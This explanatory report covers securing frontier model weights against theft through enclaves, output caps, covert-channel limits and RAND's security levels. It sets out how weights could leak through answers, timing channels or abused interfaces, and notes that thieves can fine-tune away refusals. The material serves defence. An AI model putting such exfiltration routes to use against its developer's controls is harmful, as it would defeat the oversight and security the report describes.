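# Narrow, rate-limited interfaces as the only path to frontier model weights

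## What model weights are and why their size matters

Narrow, rate-limited interfaces to model weights are a family of security designs that protect the most capable AI models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them and knows the model's structure can run it without its developer. These designs keep the weights on an isolated set of machines, the weight enclave, where not even the developer's engineers can open them as a file. People use or study the model through an interface, a defined way to send requests or code into the enclave and get results out. An output cap limits how much data may leave the enclave in a given time. The adversary is a human thief, anyone from a dishonest employee to a capable state intelligence service, who may already control machines inside the developer's network.

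Allowing access to model weights only through a narrow, rate-limited interface is a promising way to protect them because of what they are and how much space they take up, though the same arrangement would be close to useless for most secrets.

### Inside a language model

A large language model is a long calculation. Its architecture fixes which operations happen, in what order, and on tables of what shape. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers used in those operations, and training sets their values. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on text from an enormous collection, measures how badly it predicts that text (the training loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

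Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimates in its report on weight theft that three words make about four tokens. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Each step of inference produces logits, one score for every token that could come next. Software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

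Kimi K3 illustrates the quantities involved. It is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the weights for anyone to download. The model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each step produces about 160,000 logits, but an ordinary user sees only the one token that results. The model also computes activations, the intermediate values between input and logits. It has 93 layers and represents each token inside them with lists of 7,168 numbers. Researchers study these activations to learn how a model arrived at an answer, and they contain far more data than the answer itself.

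A gradient is a set of values that measures how a change in each parameter, or in each part of an input, would change the training loss. A gradient over all the parameters has one value per parameter. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, to teach it a skill or alter its behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. It usually includes the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into adjustments of the weights, which makes it a larger file than the finished weights. A checkpoint from late in training is worth about as much to a thief as the finished weights.

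### What a thief gains

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, not counting talent and infrastructure. It estimates that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to RAND, someone who has stolen the weights also needs only computers for inference and knowledge of the architecture, which may be recoverable from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in a podcast interview that the architecture cannot always be fully worked out from the weights, but he counted this among the "small potatoes" beside the cost of producing them (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

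The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that serves a model over the internet can monitor requests, block some of them and close the accounts of people who abuse the service, but it can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's computers. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, as Nevo pointed out in the same interview.

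A developer can't disable a stolen copy of a model's weights the way a company can disable a stolen password by changing it. The file works offline, its holder can duplicate it at will, and it keeps working after the developer releases a newer model. The developer may not even notice the loss, because the original stays where it was. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

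Rodriguez raised with Nevo the objection that models age fast, so a stolen one will be second-rate within a year. Nevo answered that it depends on what one fears. In a contest between countries, obsolescence reduces the value of the theft, though the thief may still end up years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the existence of a better model elsewhere makes no difference. This seems right, so the case for strong protection rests more on the danger of a model's capabilities than on its commercial lead.

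### To read is to copy

Weights are stored on disk as ordinary files and can be copied like any other file. For example, the weights of Mistral Large 4 have been available for download since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's German-language news report *Mistral Large 4*, and companies and researchers can run the model on their own servers instead of through Mistral's cloud. If Mistral had kept the weights secret, an employee with read access (the ability to obtain the stored values themselves) could have made the same transfer with a single copy command.

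File permissions can't stop someone with read access from copying the weights, because a program that reads them to answer questions reads the same bytes as a program that writes them to another disk. The number of people with read access therefore matters a great deal. Nevo gives an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and the head of the company is 98% confident in each one. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

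The result depends heavily on the 98% figure, which is Nevo's illustration, not a measurement. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. The calculation also treats the employees as independent. But it leaves out a risk that would raise the estimate, since an intruder who takes over the account or laptop of any of the 50 gains that person's access, however honest the person is. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought a cut that large was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that constrained interfaces ease the conflict, because staff can keep working with a model whose weights they cannot read.

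### A trillion parameters on disk

The rest of this report uses a model with one trillion parameters as its example. Its file size depends on how precisely the developer stores each parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). Rounding each parameter to 8 bits reduces this to 1 TB, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to 0.5 TB. The calculations below use 1 TB unless otherwise stated.

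The example is realistic. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but open-weight models allow a direct check. Mistral (2026) gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.1 TB at 16 bits and a little over 1 TB at 8. Mistral lists only 52 billion of these as "active" because the model is a mixture of experts. Each step of the calculation uses four of 128 specialised subnetworks, plus one that is always in use, according to news.at. Different tokens use different experts, so anyone who wants the whole model needs all 1.05 trillion parameters.

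Published file sizes agree with the arithmetic. Simon Willison's weblog note *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) lists the repository for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, at 958.52 gigabytes. That is close to 8 bits per parameter and to the 1 TB of the running example. Four months later, Moonshot released a version with the same number of parameters in a 4-bit format (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up about half a terabyte. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. That is about what one would expect from the 4-bit format Moonshot lists for it, since such formats store some scaling factors as well as the rounded numbers.

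RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models already reached terabytes and would grow substantially. The Kimi series only partly supports this. Between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later, the parameter count grew 2.8-fold, but the files grew only about 1.6-fold because Moonshot stored each parameter in fewer bits. For a defender, the relevant size is the number of bytes a thief must move, which can grow more slowly than the parameter count.

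### Answers are small

The central idea is to keep a model's weights where they are and send out its answers through an interface too narrow to carry the weights. According to RAND, most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and the large size of the weight files makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, or roughly 4.5 kilobytes of English text. The weights in the running example are about as large as 220 million such answers. A person who received one answer every minute, day and night, would need more than 400 years to receive that much data.

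The same gap determines how long a theft takes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in offices, copying out 1 TB takes a little over two hours. If total outflow is capped at one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, even if the thief uses all of the capacity. In that time the developer may discover the intruder or replace the compromised machines. Unlike most security measures, the cap works even if nobody recognises the theft. Monitoring software has to tell a malicious transfer from an innocent one, and a skilled attacker will disguise the difference, but a cap on total outflow slows both kinds of transfer.

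A rate limit does little to protect small secrets. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long and would pass through the one-megabit connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. E-mails and documents are larger, but an intruder can choose the few that matter. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo describes to Rodriguez and Harris, a group thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service planted malware in more than 200 organisations through the updates of a widely used software product. The group copied e-mails, documents and certificates for around 14 months before anyone caught it. A cap that stretched the theft of a terabyte over three months would hardly have slowed it. A rate limit doesn't protect a model's architecture either. RAND observes that the architecture can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", whereas no engineer could memorise a trillion weights.

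Stealing only part of a weight file is also less useful than stealing part of a mailbox, which helps the defender. A tenth of a company's e-mails may include the one worth having, but an arbitrary tenth of a weight file usually won't run as a model, so the thief has to get most of the file out. Because a thief can compress the weights or leave out the less important ones, the relevant measure is the effective size, the smallest amount of data that would still give the thief a usable copy.

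Comparing the weights with a single answer makes the defender's position look somewhat better than it is. A popular service sends out many answers, and 220 million a day of the length assumed above would contain as many bytes as the weights. Output that is small for each user can therefore be large across the whole service. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about limiting the output rate of systems with access to the weights. RAND reports a heated debate in which some experts called such limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming it. Weights are large enough that a limit could work, but their size alone doesn't settle whether a developer can set one low enough to be effective, or how much that would harm legitimate work.

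### RAND's levels of attacker and defence

How low is low enough depends on the attacker, and RAND's report supplies the usual scale. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that a system at each level can probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals who put moderate effort into any one target. SL3 is for criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is for most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top countries can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of them. Restricted interfaces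 to the weights are first required at SL3, where software makes copying harder. SL4 adds a hardware-enforced limit on the output rate, and SL5 tightens access further by keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

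## The confinement problem and the measurement of covert channels

A weight enclave has to run software that reads the weights and sends results outside. If an attacker has tampered with that software, it can hide pieces of the weights in those results. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described the general problem of letting a program work on secret data while preventing it from passing the data to anyone but its caller.

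### Lampson's confined program

In Lampson's setting, a customer gives confidential data to someone else's program, called a service, and worries that it will send the data to the service's owner. If a service computes wrong results, the customer has those results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson wanted rules that would prevent any program from leaking, and he accepted that some programs would stop working under them.

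Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. Less obviously, the service can encode data in the amount it charges, because the owner must receive a copy of the bill. He estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

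The service can also leak data without sending a message. If the operating system refuses to let a program write to a file while another program is reading it, the service can open and close a file to signal ones and zeros, and an accomplice can read the signal by testing whether the file is free. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, while a program on the same machine measures the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the data through as long as the effect isn't zero.

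He sorted these routes into three categories. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an unconfined program can read, including the state of a file lock. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs the service needs to do its job. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information. Later writers, including those at the US Defense Department, also count hidden storage channels as covert.

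Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it also called no other program, it could not leak, but he considered total isolation impractical because even routine requests to the operating system are calls. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs that are either trusted or confined themselves, which means the customer has to trust the operating system. For the remaining channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk operations until its load matched what the customer had specified. Because this could take a lot of computing resources, Lampson suggested that a customer willing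 to accept some leakage could instead limit the capacity of the covert channels.

### Answers as a legitimate channel

A developer that keeps model weights in an enclave is in the position of Lampson's customer. The weights correspond to the confidential data, the inference software to the service, and the thief to the service's owner, who receives the leaked data. The model's answers are a legitimate channel because they are meant to carry information out, but tampered software could leak weight values through them, either encoded in the choice of words or printed as digits. The timing of the answers is a covert channel because it is not meant to carry information.

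Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate it in advance, but a user who could calculate a model's answer in advance would not need the model. Lampson also allowed a trusted intermediary to do the calculation. An intermediary that could check a model's answers would need the weights too, so it would have to be inside the enclave and remain free of the tampering. The ban on memory doesn't help much either. It stops a service from saving one caller's data for a later caller, but the weights are present during every call, and the thief's request can specify which block of them to send next.

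The remaining option is to limit capacity. Lampson proposed this as a compromise for covert channels, and in an enclave it becomes the main defence against leaks through the legitimate channel.

### Measuring capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. The idea comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for companies that sold computers to the US military, gives the formula for a channel without noise:

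C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t goes to infinity

Here N(t) is the number of different messages that take exactly t units of time to send. In a timing channel, the sender chooses among signals of different durations, t₁, t₂ and so on. Every message starts with one of these signals, so N(t) = N(t − t₁) + N(t − t₂) + …. N(t) grows roughly like xᵗ, where x is the positive solution of x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) + … = 1, and the capacity is log₂ x.

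*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) works out the capacity of a channel with two signals, which last 1 and 2 units of time. If N(t) is the number of different messages that last exactly t units, then N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). The counts for 1 to 5 units are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The ratio between successive counts approaches (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, about 0.69 bits per unit of time. A sender who used both signals equally often would get slightly less, about 0.67 bits per unit, because the best code uses the short signal for about 62% of the signals sent. Adding signals of 3, 4, 5 and more units raises the capacity towards a limit of 1 bit per unit.

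Most real channels are noisy. For these, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity as the largest value of

(H(X) − H(X|Y)) / E(T)

that the sender can reach by changing how often each signal occurs. H(X) is the information in the signal sent, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about it that remains after the receiver has seen the output, and E(T) is the average duration of a signal. A defender can therefore reduce capacity by making signals slower or by adding noise, and both can hurt honest users. One of their examples is a database that accepts an update only if every user votes for it, so that a malicious program can signal a 1 by voting against. The system could hide this signal by making every user refuse at random with probability p. With 15 users, an honest update would then need 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average, which is about 5 when p is 0.1 and about 210 when p is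 0.3.

The National Computer Security Center's guide applies the noiseless formula to the Secure Xenix operating system running on an IBM PS/2. A channel that signals by filling the system's table of files in use has a capacity of 47.6 bits per second. Another, which signals by whether a directory is empty, has a capacity of about 0.5 bits per second. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that no other program is running and that sender and receiver lose no time synchronising.

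### The thresholds of 1985

The US Department of Defense (1985) quantified tolerable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that handle classified information. The standard covered multilevel systems, which hold data of different classifications on one machine and serve users with different clearances. In such a system, a malicious program running at the secret level might signal to a program at the unclassified level.

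The Department of Defense gave these numbers in a guideline, separate from the binding requirements. It called a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not think a computer should be called secure if information could leak from it as fast as a common device normally produced output. It considered channels below 1 bit per second "acceptable in most application environments", since the design of any multilevel system included some slow channels that would be expensive to slow down further. The department also recognised that some systems could not remove every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. It therefore asked for the ability to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

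The 1993 guide interprets this more strictly. It recommends eliminating channels above 0.1 bits per second where possible and slowing the rest to 1 bit per second or less, but acknowledges that no specific policy justifies either number. It also notes that the criteria require only the ability to audit, which limits the deterrent, and that an auditor generally can't discover what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) describes the criteria's evaluation classes as obsolete and says multilevel systems rarely gave their most demanding customers the security they wanted.

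The criteria also make an assumption about insiders that fits model weights badly. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need a covert channel to compromise secret data. The 1993 guide likewise ignores channels that only administrators can exploit, on the grounds that administrators have better ways to leak. This is reasonable for documents, which a person can read and remember, but a dishonest engineer without read access to the weights needs a covert channel just as an outsider does.

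### A key and a terabyte

The 1985 thresholds do not depend on the size of the secret. The table compares a 256-bit encryption key with the 1 TB (8 trillion bits) of weights in the running example.

| Rate of leak | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
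| 10,000 bits per second | 0.03 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 million bits per second | 0.0003 seconds | 93 days |

A covert channel slow enough for the Department of Defense to call acceptable can leak the encryption key in a few minutes, but leaking the weights would take about 2,500 years even through a channel a hundred times faster.

The National Computer Security Center's guide makes a similar comparison. Its first example is a computer that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Leaking one image takes about 200 seconds, so the channel can carry up to 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide describes this threat as negligible and would allow an even faster channel. Its other example is a system that generates 64-bit keys, each valid for a login session of about eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits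 per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, and the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

The reasoning about images is questionable, because a spy may want one particular image and could get it in only 200 seconds. The reasoning is stronger for model weights, because a partial copy is of little use.

The times in the table assume a single channel, but an enclave for a frontier model may contain thousands of machines. According to the guide, evaluators can add the rates of parallel channels, although the 1985 criteria neither required nor recommended that they do so. If 10,000 machines each leaked 100 bits per second, the total would be a million bits per second, which would shorten the theft of 1 TB from 2,500 years to 93 days. At 1 bit per second each, the theft would take 25 years. To protect weights, a developer therefore has to limit the total rate across all channels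 rather than only the rate of each one.

The criteria also leave out the largest channel, which is the answers themselves. A multilevel system exists to keep secret information from flowing to people without clearance, so an evaluator could concentrate on hidden routes. An enclave, however, sends answers out all day. A single answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 36,000 bits of text, as much as a covert channel of 100 bits per second carries in six minutes. Even if a developer closed every covert channel, this larger one would remain open unless the volume of answers were also limited.

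### Short secrets and long files

Moskowitz and Kang object to judging a channel by its capacity alone. They describe a channel whose first signal takes 1 clock tick and whose later signals each take twice as long as the one before. Each signal carries one bit without error. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks. They also mention a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but it could leak a 64-bit key immediately.

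They propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer decides what length of message matters, how quickly it would have to leak to do harm, and how accurately it would have to arrive. In their example, it may not matter whether a 10-bit message leaks in a second or a week. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a related distinction between systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information escapes at a high enough continuous rate. It too challenges Shannon capacity, the traditional measure.

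Weights belong mostly to the second group. Moskowitz and Kang consider capacity an adequate measure for very long files sent over a long period. Their doubling channel would be useless for stealing a model, because if a tick lasted a microsecond, the first 40 bits would take almost 13 days. But the objection still applies fully to the keys that decrypt stored weights, which need a different kind of protection.

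Part of it applies to the weights too, because capacity is a long-run average and can hide a large burst. A gigabit connection that opened for a little over two hours and then closed forever would have a capacity of zero but carry the whole terabyte. The 1993 guide similarly warns that transient channels matter if they can leak a large volume before they disappear. A limit on output therefore has to hold over short periods as well as on average.

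### The Pump

Capacity can also guide the design of a device. The Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, moves messages from a system with a low classification ("Low") to one with a high classification ("High"). Information may flow in this direction, but reliable communication requires an acknowledgement in return, so that Low knows whether to send a message again. A malicious program on the High side can delay each acknowledgement by one or two units of time, creating the two-signal channel described above.

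The Pump sits between the two systems and stores messages in a buffer. It acknowledges each message from Low as soon as the message is in the buffer, and High collects messages at its own pace. Buffering alone is not enough, because if High stops collecting, the buffer fills and Low has to wait until High removes a message, which puts High in control of the timing again.

Kang and Moskowitz therefore had the Pump add a random delay to each acknowledgement. The Pump adjusts the average delay so that Low's waiting time follows a moving average of High's recent response times. Low then sends about as fast as High receives, and the buffer seldom fills. A program on the High side that stalls to send a signal also raises the moving average, which slows its later signals. The random delay has no fixed maximum, because High could otherwise stall for longer than the maximum and send a noise-free signal.

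Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the Pump divides the worst-case capacity by the number of messages its buffer can hold. If the fastest possible acknowledgement takes a millisecond, an ordinary connection could leak up to 1,000 bits per second, and a Pump with room for 100 messages would reduce this to 10. The estimate is not a complete proof, because they relied on judgement instead of a full analysis for one of the three attacks they considered. In *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010) later modelled the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback, and they say they were the first to do so. The laboratory had two prototypes by 1996, but *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) still reported difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

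In the example with a one-millisecond acknowledgement, the Pump would increase the time needed to steal a 256-bit key from a quarter of a second to 26 seconds. It would increase the time needed to steal 1 TB from about 250 years to 25,000 years, though the weights were already fairly safe from that channel. An enclave could still use a Pump for incoming software updates or training data, where the acknowledgements are the only outgoing traffic. The Pump would not limit leaks through the contents of the model's answers, because a random delay only obscures when a message arrives.

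## What the security frameworks require

The US military guidelines of 1985 and 1993 gave numerical thresholds for hidden channels but did not limit ordinary output. RAND proposed also limiting the ordinary output of machines that hold model weights. It published an interim report on weight theft in 2023 and the final version in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six information-security specialists from government. An appendix lists the minimum measures that RAND estimates are needed for each of the five security levels. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

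### Using the weights without reading them

At SL2, a company keeps the weights on servers instead of laptops, encrypts them and logs access to them. The whole development team may still have access, and a researcher may copy the weights to another server as long as the same protections apply there. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, staff cannot make further copies on their own, and nobody gets direct read access, not even people with permission to work with the model. The ban on direct read access protects against dishonest employees and against outsiders who have taken over employees' accounts or laptops.

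Authorised users reach the weights through software that makes copying harder. RAND suggests three kinds of interface and lets the security team add others or reject any it considers too weak. Every interface to every copy of the weights has to meet at least one approved constraint, because a thief would need only one unprotected copy.

The most restrictive kind of interface is a set of narrow functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes in text and returns the chosen tokens or the logits. For fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, RAND suggests two functions that only trusted researchers may call. The first runs the model forwards, taking in embedding vectors (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) and returning the results of the final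 layer. The researcher then works out how those results should change and sends the corresponding gradients to the second function, which runs the model backwards and returns gradients for the inputs. RAND doesn't say where the weights are updated, but it would have to be inside the enclave, because a gradient over all the parameters is about as large as the weight file that the interface is supposed to keep there.

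Certifying a function takes more than checking that it doesn't copy the weight file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. A single call reveals almost nothing, but a program can repeat the call until it has every weight. RAND also warns against a function that lets an engineer run the model with any loss function and returns the loss. Developers sometimes include the weights in the loss, for instance to penalise large values, so an engineer could define a "loss" that equals one chosen weight.

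Certified functions cover only the work that somebody anticipated. For more exploratory research, RAND would let authorised users run any code on the weights, in an environment that caps the total output, for example at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. A server might have one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND argues that researchers could work within such a limit because a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, and the example allows about 890. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50.

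The right limit on output rate depends on the effective size of the weights. RAND advises assuming 4-bit weights, because models rounded to 4 bits still perform decently, and warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends setting limits as if the effective size were at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. It doubts that 1% of the weights would be much use to anyone, but says this could change. It also warns that limiting the output rate may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

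The third kind of interface allows arbitrary code and unlimited output, but only on a computer or network with no outside connections. The company disables USB ports and Bluetooth, and guards keep phones and storage devices from entering or leaving the room. A person can then leak only what they can memorise or write on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though it is expensive and hard to extend to many people. RAND also expects that checking people for hidden electronics may become harder.

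### How many people, and who may copy

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run arbitrary code with capped output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. These figures are probably rough guides, since the same appendix gives 50 accounts as an example limit for people with output quotas. Access must also be temporary, so people have to renew their permissions, and no outside company's service may access the weights.

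A company sometimes needs a full copy of the weights, for example to open a new data centre. Several people must approve each request, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, which all stay under the same access controls, and the company monitors and records the copying. Requiring several approvals prevents one dishonest person from making a copy alone. Even with only 20 people, if the company were 98% confident in each of them, as in Nevo's example, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one was dishonest.

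The same reasoning applies to the interface's software, because an attacker who can rewrite it can remove its limits. RAND requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and tells companies to check for ways around this rule, such as a command that forces a change through. It also wants the code that accesses the weights to be simple and to rely on as little outside software as possible. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals, meet none of its three constraints because they give the user full access to the weights.

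### Moving the limits into hardware

SL3 relies on software to enforce the limits, and a capable intelligence agency may be able to take over that software. At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from everything else. The setup may be a single device or a whole data centre, and if it is a data centre, even the company's own offices count as outside it. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide this.

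Hardware then limits every continuous output connection from the protected setup, for example through limited-capacity cables. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total across all connections below some share of the weights' size, such as 5%, and says more research is needed to choose the right figure. The SL4 cap is a larger change from SL3 than it appears from the percentage, because it also covers answers to customers, while the SL3 cap applies only to people who run their own code. For the 1 TB model, 5% a year is 50 GB, or about 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day, which is very little for a popular service.

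All traffic also has to pass through special boundary hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND mentions field-programmable gate arrays, chips with circuits that engineers configure for a task, and application-specific integrated circuits, whose function the manufacturer fixes permanently. The hardware should have few features and accept only simple requests for inference and, if necessary, for training or fine-tuning. An intruder who controlled an ordinary server at the boundary could install a program to forward whatever he wanted, but on a chip that runs no programs, he would have to find a flaw in a much simpler design. Read literally, this rule seems to stop researchers from uploading their own code from outside, which SL3 allows, so they would have to run it from within the protected setup.

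SL4 also makes it harder to change the interface secretly. RAND proposes a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the interface's code. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight, before anyone else saw it. The company also has to attack its own system. Inside the protected setup, it runs software that keeps trying to copy itself to an internet address. A team also starts from the server with the weights and looks for ways to get data out.

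### An isolated network or a sealed device

For SL5, RAND gives two ways to store the weights, and a company would probably use both. One is a completely isolated network, where RAND expects companies to do training and any research that needs direct access to the weights. Taking information out should be rare, and several people must review and approve it each time. The information is encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, which is 10 GB for the 1 TB model. RAND suggests optical discs. No more than 50 GB a month may leave the network in total, including on USB devices, hard drives and paper documents.

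The isolated network can't serve customers, so RAND also proposes a device modeled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request, for instance to sign a document, without ever releasing them. The proposed device would hold model weights and could perform only inference and fine-tuning. The weights would exist only inside its trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that runs approved code and hides its memory from the rest of the machine. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect the device against physical attack.

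The hardware would also restrict the loss function and other fine-tuning settings. RAND wants these restrictions tight enough that nobody could extract the weights, even with every request a module is likely to receive in its lifetime. After training, the company would load the weights into modules inside the isolated network, and no other storage device containing the weights could leave the network.

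RAND considers this design far more robust than its other proposals, because no person or group could do anything with the weights except send a few predetermined kinds of request. But it would not stop someone from misusing those requests, and RAND knew of no existing implementation. RAND leaves several design questions open, including how modules would exchange weights during training, whether one module may copy its weights to another when demand rises, and how to stop someone from extracting the weights through gradients and inference results. A frontier model needs many chips working together at high speed, so the sealed unit would have to be much larger and more complicated than any device that guards a cryptographic key.

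### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mostly about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those expected to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

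The experts also disagree about whether output limits work and how much they would harm legitimate use. RAND gives little of the reasoning on either side, but its appendix has material for both. A researcher who reads results on a screen rarely needs more than a few hundred bits per second, so a cap that would make theft take many years need not interfere with the work. But a limit of 5% a year would cripple a company with millions of customers, and raising it enough to serve them all might give a thief enough capacity too. Opponents can also point to RAND's uncertainty about the effective size, since a cap that is safe now may not be once compression improves. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different uses of the model in mind.

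RAND's limits for SL3 suggest a way to satisfy both sides of the dispute over how many people should have access, because they separate kinds of access that the two sides tend to lump together. Only 20 people can copy the weights, close to the low tens that the stricter experts wanted, while 100 can run code on them under an output cap.

Almost everyone agreed that confidential computing is valuable. It uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep data hidden even while a chip is processing it. In 2024, though, RAND described the technology for AI chips as immature.

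### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND described what SL5 would require but left much of the engineering open. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to fill in the details. According to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to enable US AI companies to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. The institute thinks that, without such preparation, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

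Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They concentrate on things like buildings and chips because these take years to arrange. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their acknowledgements name senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they note that being named doesn't imply endorsement.

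The draft describes two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its most dangerous models. It may link several sites through encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of the weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of this network. Everything that needs direct access to the weights must run inside an enclave, including training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and any transfer too large for its output limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

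The outer layer also protects the company's research and software, which are too small for an output cap to keep secret. RAND notes in a separate report that such algorithmic insights can leak through an ordinary conversation or a visible screen. It estimates that better algorithms have had roughly the same effect as tripling computing power every year, so stealing them could save a rival years of work.

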